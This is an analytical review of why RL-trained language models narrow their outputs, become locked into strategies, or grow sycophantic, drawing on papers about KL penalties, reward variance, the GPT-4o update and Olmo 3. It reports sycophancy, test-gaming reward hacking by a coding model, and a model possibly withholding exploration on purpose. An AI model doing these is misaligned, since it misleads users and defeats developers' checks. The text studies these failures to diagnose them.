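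A larger beta doesn't make the policy follow people's preferences if the reference model is far from them. Suppose 60% of people prefer X but the reference gives it only 1% of the time. At a beta of 1, the optimal policy gives X 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one answer practically disappears, preference collapse. Their argument assumes that the reward captures human preferences exactly, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that training reaches the optimum. Even then, the policy is guaranteed to match people's proportions only if beta is 1 and the reference gives every answer equal probability, which no real language model does.

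They also report that a small beta causes collapse on its own. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a beta of 0.1 turns a preference above 70% into a probability above 99%. They caution that reward models often overfit their training comparisons, in which case a beta other than 1 may correct the scale of the reward.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by sampling pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, one response was far more likely than the other under the reference model, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. This is weak evidence of collapse among strategies. The probability of a long response is a product of many token probabilities, so the probabilities of two responses of different lengths can easily differ by a huge factor. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the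 imbalance. A strategy's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of wording it, so two strategies can be equally likely even though hardly any two individual responses are.

On Llama-2-7B at a beta of 1, a modified penalty reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by about 30%, from a KL divergence of 2.23 to 1.57. Dropping the reference model sometimes produced broken text, including one response that repeated the word "thank" over and over. The reference model can't simply be removed, because it also keeps the output fluent.

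### Do common settings ask for a single peak?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, extend the argument to reinforcement learning in general. They treat training as an attempt to match the target distribution $\pi^\star$, and argue that common settings specify a target with most of its probability in one place. The ratio between any two answers in the target is

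$$\frac{\pi^\star(y_1)}{\pi^\star(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

A small beta makes the exponential factor enormous if the rewards differ, whereas equal rewards leave the reference model's proportions unchanged.

In RLHF, two answers rarely get the same score, so the exponential factor usually changes their relative probabilities. In outcome-based RL, every correct answer typically earns the same reward, so as beta approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model's distribution over correct answers. If 95% of the reference model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra and 5% use geometry, the target has the same proportions.

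"Designed to mode collapse" therefore seems too strong a description of outcome-based RL. Its target neither adds nor removes variety among correct answers. If geometry falls from 5% of correct solutions to nearly none, something other than the target must be the cause, perhaps the random imbalances that Li and colleagues simulated. A run without a KL penalty has no single target for the policy to match.

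GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether the target matters in practice by raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers just enough to make all good answers equally probable in the target. Language models and models that design molecules then produced more varied outputs without losing quality. This supports their view that the target's shape contributes to narrowness, but it doesn't show how much it contributes in an ordinary run.

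Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, offer a different explanation for models trained to reason, based on how training measures distance from the target. The reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, heavily penalizes a policy for giving answers that are very unlikely under the target, but only mildly penalizes it for leaving out some of the likely ones. A model that cannot match a target with several peaks may therefore settle on one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition does not necessarily apply to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both explanations could be partly right, since a policy that matches a narrow target perfectly will be narrow, and an imperfect policy may be narrow even if its target isn't.

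### Raters' preference for familiar text

So far, equally good answers have kept the reference model's proportions. This changes if raters prefer text because it is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this tendency typicality bias and models the reward as an answer's true merit $u$ plus a bonus for being likely. If the reference model supplies the measure of likelihood,

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

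where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers have equal merit and the reference model gives the more familiar one 60% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the optimal policy raises that share to 69% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 99% when $\beta$ is 0.01. The bias therefore makes the model's most common way of answering more common, even when that way is no better than the others. The size of the bias is hard to estimate because clear writing is often both better and more predictable, and we can't tell from a rater's choice which of the two mattered.

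Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models were strongly biased towards formats such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. A small beta amplifies this format bias in the same way as typicality bias, and it would do the same to a slight preference for being agreed with. In outcome-based RL no rater scores the answers, so these biases cannot enter through the reward, though the starting model may already have them from earlier preference training.

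### Does the KL penalty guarantee variety?

One objection is that, with a KL penalty, every answer that is possible under the reference model stays possible under the optimal policy, because the exponential in the formula is always positive. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use this argument to rule out collapse in a different kind of training. One model inserts errors into mathematical solutions and another tries to detect them, with rewards from an automatic check instead of human preferences.

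The argument is correct, but the guaranteed probability can be tiny. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward for any answer to the prompt, then

$$\pi^\star(y) \ge \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-(r_{\max}-r(y))/\beta}$$

In the 60–40 example, Y still has a 1.7% probability and appears in about 13% of batches of eight rollouts, so training gets some information about it. When 80% of people prefer X, Y's probability is about one in a million. Suppose every prompt offered this choice, and a developer sampled eight rollouts for each of 31,000 prompts, the number InstructGPT used for reinforcement learning. The chance of Y appearing even once would be about 21%. At a beta of 0.01, Y would never appear in practice.

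An answer that rare would also recover very slowly if it later became the better one. In the earlier example, with only strategies A and B left and B earning 0.4 more, B would need about 1.25 million exact updates to rise from one in a million to an even split. A KL penalty with an even reference and a beta of 0.1 would reduce this to roughly 300,000, still far more than any practical run would include. If the developer had meanwhile made the narrow model the new reference, the penalty would hold B back instead of helping it.

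The guarantee also depends on how the developer implements the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined this for outcome-based RL. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from rollouts. A simple estimate is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives a gradient that is correct on average. If the developer instead adds it to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and differentiates it there, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty doesn't systematically pull the policy towards the reference, however large beta is. GRPO usually adds a different estimate to the loss, and its gradient is also biased.

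RLHF with PPO normally includes the KL penalty in the reward, so the formula for $\pi^\star$ probably describes PPO runs better than GRPO runs. A run may still stop long before it reaches the optimum, and the policy will then be less narrow than the formula predicts.

### A reward model that barely distinguishes between usual responses

A reward learned from people can also make a better strategy hard to reach even though the optimal policy would use it. This happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy usually writes. The policy gradient from the earlier examples, $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$ for option $i$, satisfies

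$$\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(r_i-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The length of the gradient is therefore at most the standard deviation of the rewards across the policy's own responses, which makes the update small when those rewards vary little.

For example, suppose a policy uses its usual style 99.9% of the time, with a reward of 2, and a better style 0.1% of the time, with a reward of 3. The reward's standard deviation is 0.032, and the update to each style's score is 250 times smaller than it would be if the policy used both styles equally often, so training is on a plateau. Yet the objective strongly favours the better style. With this policy as the reference and a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy would use the better style 96% of the time.

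*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. A less accurate reward model can therefore be more useful for a time if its scores for the policy's usual responses differ more. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one language model well may barely change another. Developers usually judge reward models by how often they pick the response people preferred, which doesn't measure reward variance.

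GRPO partly avoids the problem by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Scores that differ by hundredths then produce updates as large as scores that differ by whole points. But if those small differences come from errors in the reward model, GRPO amplifies them. It also cannot reinforce a style that doesn't appear in the group.

### When concentration becomes lock-in

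A model that gives X 98.3% of the time isn't locked in if that is the best policy for its reward, but it may become locked in when it faces a task on which its favoured style is worse. Slocum and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic methods (reasoning directly about figures) and 40% use coordinates. A model that almost always uses synthetic methods may keep failing on a problem that needs coordinates. If it uses synthetic methods 98.3% of the time, eight attempts have about a 13% chance of including at least one coordinate solution, compared with 98% if the model had kept the 60–40 split.

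The exact optimum would not make this mistake if the reward model scored the coordinate solution higher on that problem, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so it may carry over a habit from problems where synthetic methods scored better, which would be lock-in. If the reward model instead scores the failed synthetic solution higher, the reward is wrong, and better search under the same reward would not help.

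Concentration can also cause lock-in later, by leaving training with too few alternatives to learn from. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a version of this when they used DPO on their persona task, which has a rule-based reward. Diversity fell further when the model generated new training responses during training than when it learned from a fixed set. The newly generated training data became less varied as the model's answers grew more alike.

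The same could happen when outcome-based RL follows preference training, although none of these studies tracked a strategy from one stage to the next. Suppose two rounds of preference training at a beta of 0.1 have reduced the share of attempts that use coordinates from half to 0.03%, and a checker now rewards only correct answers. Even if coordinates work far better on the new problems, they will appear in only about one in 400 groups of eight rollouts.

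## How does lock-in differ from sycophancy?

A locked-in model gets less reward than it could, whereas a sycophantic model may already be getting the maximum. Developers who confuse the two can make sycophancy worse, because if agreement gets a higher reward, more thorough exploration makes the model agree more often.

### What counts as sycophancy

To measure sycophancy, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take the average rate at which a policy endorses users' false beliefs:

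$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[A(x,y)]$$

where $x$ ranges over prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the response endorses that belief and 0 if it corrects it. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think so. A model that says yes because of the added remark is sycophantic. If it also says yes to the plain question, it simply doesn't know the answer, and Shapira and colleagues don't count that as sycophancy. The formula alone can't separate the two cases, so a test also needs the same question without the user's view.

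Many questions have no answer key, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first label the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Their automated grader matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 responses.

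### How optimisation can increase agreement

Shapira and colleagues start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^\star \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Their paper uses the inverse of the beta used here, so a larger value there means a weaker pull back. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with the false belief, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and its correcting responses. The optimal policy then changes the rate of agreement by

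$$P^\star(\text{agree}) - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$, or equivalently, when agreement and $e^{r/\beta}$ have a positive covariance across the reference model's responses.

Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time, agreeing earns 1.0, correcting earns 0.5, and beta is 0.5. Then $m_1 = e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $m_0 = e^{1} \approx 2.72$, so

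$$P^\star(\text{agree}) = \frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54$$

Training raises agreement from 30% to about 54%, and would raise it to 98.5% at a beta of 0.1. The policy is the best one for its reward, so the agreement does not come from a failed search.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small when the reference model nearly always does the same thing. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would reach 2.7% at a beta of 0.5.

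When beta is large, the change is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward, divided by beta. In the example, this gives 21 percentage points, while the exact figure is 24. Under such weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing responses earn more on average than corrections.

### Why agreement might earn more

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. More generally, if the reward model fits people's preferences exactly, the average gap equals

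$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing response and $y_0$ a correction. Shapira and colleagues use this quantity as their measure of rater bias.

The average gap, $B$, can be negative even when agreeing responses win more often than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but $B$ is −0.09 because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Very weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement slightly. At a beta of 0.1, however, the optimal policy drops the terrible responses and keeps the rest, and agreement rises from 30% to 96%. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that extreme rewards can reverse the direction in this way. This matters because beta is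 usually small, so the average gap, though easier to measure, can point in the wrong direction.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they did not test this.

Preference data lean only slightly towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred responses with the alternatives in three datasets and found that the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of that preference is harmless because it concerned valid claims. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3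 in Community Alignment, so the preference for agreement depends heavily on who rates the responses and how.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators have no broad taste for flattery, which seems right. But even a weak preference can have a large effect when beta is small. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the comparisons that were not ties. If a reward model learned an equally strong preference for agreeing with false claims, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 would agree with them about 94% of the time, up from 30%.

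### Measuring the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

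On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. On the rest, the correcting responses scored higher. The share was similar across reward models, and the larger ones were no better. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. The two instructions may have produced different styles, in which case a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would appear to favour agreement.

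They next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. For each prompt, they sampled $N$ responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$N$, which doesn't change the model's weights. Sycophancy rose with $N$ where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. This result partly follows from the method, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to choose the responses, although they measured the gap on a different model's responses. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO, but this compares only one pair of models.

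### Does preference training account for most sycophancy?

Preference training is probably not the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families after each training stage, using one benchmark each for giving way to rebuttals, agreeing with opinions and flattering the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

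The largest rise in opinion agreement in OLMo 3, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came later still. Yang and colleagues describe that stage as outcome-based RL, so raters' bias should not have entered through its reward. Preferences may have influenced the model earlier, since models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

A small average change is compatible with the theory. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, optimisation should raise sycophancy on the first group and lower it on the second, so the average might barely change. Yang and colleagues did not split their prompts by reward gap, so this explanation is still a guess.

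*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with this account. Sycophantic agreement rose sharply in its OLMo 3 model during DPO, although an automated judge found agreement in 5.93% of the preferred responses and 6.41% of the rejected ones. The model evidently learned sycophancy from something other than more frequent agreement in the preferred responses. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's increase during DPO was only 3.3 points on their rebuttal test. The results probably differ because the two papers test pushback differently.

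Different kinds of sycophancy also seem to begin at different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Even the base models leaned towards an answer that somebody in the prompt had endorsed. But when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers, while the post-trained models, from supervised fine-tuning onwards, often gave theirs up. In the Tülu 3 family, DPO then made the models do this less.

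### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

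OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward.

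The tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

If this account is right, training raised the reward as intended, but the mixture of rewards was badly chosen. OpenAI accordingly promised to change the feedback, not the amount of exploration. Because OpenAI went back to an older version, the episode doesn't show whether a corrected reward would have fixed the model.

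### What each diagnosis predicts

Sycophancy depends on the user's view, whereas lock-in can occur without one. For example, the agent that questioned simulated patients became locked in even though it wasn't trying to please anyone.

If a developer changes one thing at a time, the results should therefore differ between sycophancy and lock-in. The table assumes a pure case of each. The reward favours agreement in the sycophancy column and already favours the better strategy in the lock-in column.

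| Change | Sycophancy | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the user's stated view | The answer moves towards the new view | The strategy stays the same |
| Correct the reward and keep training | Agreement with false views falls | Little changes, because the reward was already right |
| Explore more under the same reward | Agreement stays or rises | The model finds the better strategy and earns more |
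| Change the task so that another strategy wins | The model adopts the new strategy but still defers to the user | The model keeps the old strategy and earns less than it could |

Altering the user's view is the cheapest of these tests, but a simple count of changed answers can mislead. Yao and colleagues measure how far the model's own answer is ahead of the one the user suggests, as a difference in log-probability. They call the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead the push:

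$$\text{push} = \text{lead before} - \text{lead after}$$

A push of 2 from the user changes the model's answer when its lead is 1 but not when its lead is 3, though the user's influence is the same in both cases. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so many trained models changed their answers less often though they were no less open to influence. A large lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct, which can look like in-task lock-in.

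A model can show both lock-in and sycophancy. When the user named another answer after the first reply, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. A test also needs a control in which the prompt only mentions an option, because in Yao and colleagues' experiments a bare mention had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

Information about the user can make a model more sycophantic even when the claim stays the same. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points when a matching user profile came directly before the question. The weights were the same in both conditions, so training lock-in cannot explain the difference.

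Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a small experiment on how changing the reward affects sycophancy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against an automated judge, so the reward came from neither human raters nor checkable outcomes. Some of the judge's scoring rules stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony, while matched rules played them down. After 1,000 steps, the rules that stressed these values had produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than the matched rules. This shows that the reward can change sycophancy, but the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have that effect. Values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and decreased it in others.

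In the best-of-$N$ results, exploring more responses produced more agreement when the reward favoured agreement. If a locked-in model found a better strategy by exploring more, its locked-in behaviour should instead become less common.

### When agreement becomes a locked strategy

Sycophancy can turn into lock-in if the model stops producing corrections and the developer then fixes the reward. In the earlier example, a beta of 0.06 would push agreement above 99.9%. Suppose the developer then reverses the rewards, so that correcting a false belief earns 1.0 and agreeing earns 0.5. If the model still corrects only one user in a thousand, a correction appears in about one in 125 groups of eight rollouts.

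The model could already correct users, and the repaired reward favours doing so. With exact updates, two separate scores and a learning rate of 1, it would take about 1,000 updates for the model to correct users half the time. If the training budget is shorter than that, all three conditions for lock-in hold.

The choice of reference model can also keep a model sycophantic after the reward is repaired. If the developer uses the sycophantic model as the new reference and sets beta to 0.1, the optimal policy under the repaired reward still agrees 87% of the time. More exploration wouldn't help, because the KL penalty makes that policy optimal. With the original reference, which agreed 30% of the time, the optimal policy would correct the user 99.7% of the time.

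Shapira and colleagues propose a milder fix that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the first example it is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap. Agreement then stays at the reference model's 30%, so any sycophancy from earlier stages remains. The fix also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users only imply their views.

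Shapira and colleagues report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by using a penalty of this kind with best-of-$N$ selection. That method can choose a correction only if at least one of the $N$ samples contains one, so the result is weak evidence that the penalty would help a model that has almost stopped writing corrections.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a different obstacle by modeling an agent that represents human preferences on a single scale from honesty to agreement. Such an agent cannot represent the two as independent qualities, so it would have trouble learning that people want an answer to be both honest and supportive. The model is theoretical and doesn't establish that language models represent preferences this way. In a real network, shared weights could also make recovery easier than the two-score calculation suggests.

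### Reward hacking and missing ability

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes sycophancy as a form of it, in which the policy exploits a feature that merely correlates with high reward. That description fits when raters want the truth but the reward model has learned to reward agreement instead. If raters prefer agreement, the reward model has learned their preferences correctly. Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure to model them. On that view, a more accurate reward model wouldn't remove it.

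Reward hacking earns a model a high score for behavior its developers don't want, while lock-in keeps a model's score below what it could reach. A model can have both problems. Suppose a coding model passes 70% of its tests by writing special cases for them, although honest solutions within its ability would pass 95%. The special cases are reward hacking, and if training never moves the model to the honest solutions, it is also locked in. More exploration would help with both problems in this case.

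A model that lacks an ability can appear sycophantic or locked in. Yao and colleagues guard against this by looking for sycophancy only on questions the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. A similar check for lock-in is to tell the model to use the other strategy and see whether it can. A model might also deliberately withhold exploration, and the reward curve alone would not distinguish that from an ordinary failure to explore.

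## Is reinforcement learning the cause, or does the narrowing start earlier?

Much of a model's variety can disappear before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. In the Olmo 3 family, supervised fine-tuning removed more of it than preference training and outcome-based RL did together. RL may therefore miss a strategy because fine-tuning had already made it rare, even if RL itself causes no further narrowing.

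Earlier research linked the narrowing to RLHF. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). Newer work compares the stages of training one by one.

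### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3

For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled answers from 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3. All have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, which is one of the 13. The other 12 belong to three lineages:

- Think (three checkpoints) learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then outcome-based RL followed.
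- Instruct (three checkpoints) starts from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and continues on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces. It then has its own DPO and RL stages.
- RL-Zero (six models) skips fine-tuning and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards and training lengths.

The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from news summaries and short stories to mathematics and code. They deleted the reasoning traces before measuring, so the results apply only to final answers.

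Their main measure uses an embedding model, which turns each response into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $K$ responses with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the average distance between pairs is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. It takes the $K \times K$ table of cosines, divides it by $K$, and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 like probabilities. Then

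$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Suppose 16 responses form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between groups. The two nonzero eigenvalues are each 1/2, so the Vendi score is 2, and $D$ is 0.53. If 15 responses are identical and one is unrelated, the Vendi score is 1.26 and $D$ is 0.125. An embedding reflects topic and wording as well as method, so neither measure counts strategies.

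Between the base model and the final checkpoints, average distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Outcome-based RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
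| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The answers became more alike in content but not in vocabulary. On the story-writing task, the distance between Think's stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of how many different word sequences it used rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

The order of the stages affects these numbers because a late stage can only remove what earlier ones left. DPO removed 4 of the 38 points remaining in Think, about a tenth, and 23 of the 62 remaining in Instruct, more than a third. RL-Zero is the fairest test of what reinforcement learning does on its own, and it lost almost nothing.

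However, most of the RL-Zero models also learned little. In one attempt, they solved between 50% and 61% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that training barely changes will naturally keep its variety. So the RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model, but they are weak evidence of what would happen in a run that raised accuracy as much as Think's training did.

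### What supervised fine-tuning copies

Fine-tuning examples that resemble one another should produce a model that repeats itself. Skobelev and colleagues make this precise with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

An even split between algebra and geometry gives 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives 0.82. If $p$ is the distribution that the training examples come from and $q$ is the model's, they prove that

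$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

With a KL divergence of 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates its sources well must therefore repeat itself about as often as they do.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the respondents. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers and others less, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

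In Olmo 3, too, fine-tuning both reduced and restored variety. Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's narrow checkpoint and restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's narrowness to training on examples from two teacher models. That is plausible, but nobody has trained a version that differs only in the number of teachers, and Instruct's data also differ in format and subject. If they are right, narrow training examples can also make a model narrow, separately from failed search and the reward.

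They also tested whether writing out reasoning before the answer makes Think's answers alike, by starting each response with an empty reasoning block to suppress the reasoning. On GSM8K the distance hardly changed (0.051 with reasoning, 0.052 without), although accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. Their summarisation results contradict their conclusion that variety never recovers this way. The distance rose on all three summarisation tasks, and on the one that uses Reddit posts it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries were also much worse, so some of the recovered variety may be bad answers.

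### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer?

Losing variety among wrong answers is an improvement. To separate this from narrowing among right answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the distance over all responses and again over only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers.

On GSM8K, the distance over all responses fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, a drop of 0.121. Over correct responses it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, so about 70% of the loss remains when wrong answers are left out. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, that share is only 10% for Instruct, because most of the base model's variety came from programs that failed. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, the paper's text gives the share as 38%, but the distances it reports imply 62% to 65%.

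The comparison is imperfect because it includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, and the base model's correct answers come from fewer and probably easier prompts than Think's.

The study's clearest case of narrowing by outcome-based RL is Instruct on GSM8K. DPO had raised the distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and the RL stage then cut it to 0.078, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's distance and 45% of Instruct's distance before the stage. Removing wrong answers can explain little of this loss, because accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% and the distance among correct answers also fell, from 0.137 to 0.074. Karouzos and colleagues think the reward concentrated probability on the dominant correct strategy. GSM8K accounts for more than half of Instruct's average loss in the RL stage, so the 5% average describes neither GSM8K nor the other tasks well.

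By contrast, reinforcement learning improved one RL-Zero model a great deal without making its correct programs much more alike in structure. After a longer run with rewards for working code, the model passed about 66% of HumanEval attempts, compared with under 20% for the base model. The embedding distance between its correct programs was lower than the base model's (0.071 against 0.123), but their syntax trees were almost as varied (0.576 against 0.590).

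Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had little room to improve at 93%. But on algebra problems, where Think without its reasoning and one RL-Zero model both scored about 49%, voting still helped Think less. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

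These results cover one family of models at one size. The preference stage used DPO and the RL stages used checkable rewards, so the study does not measure how much RLHF in its original form, with a learned reward model, would narrow a model. Six of the benchmarks also overlap noticeably with the training data. For lock-in, the most serious limit is that the study deleted the reasoning traces. The final answers would look equally uniform whether a Think model tried several methods in its reasoning and then wrote up the same solution every time, or followed one method throughout.

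### Counting solved problems with pass@k

A model with less varied answers doesn't necessarily solve fewer problems. The base model solved 50.3% of geometry problems in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16), while Think solved 59.7% and Instruct solved 63.3%.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers usually sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, give the standard estimator:

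$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them include only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%. The estimator is unbiased because every set of three is a fair sample of three attempts. Putting the observed 20% success rate into $1-(1-0.2)^3$ gives 49%, and that method underestimates the chance of at least one correct answer on average. A model's score is the average of the estimates over all problems.

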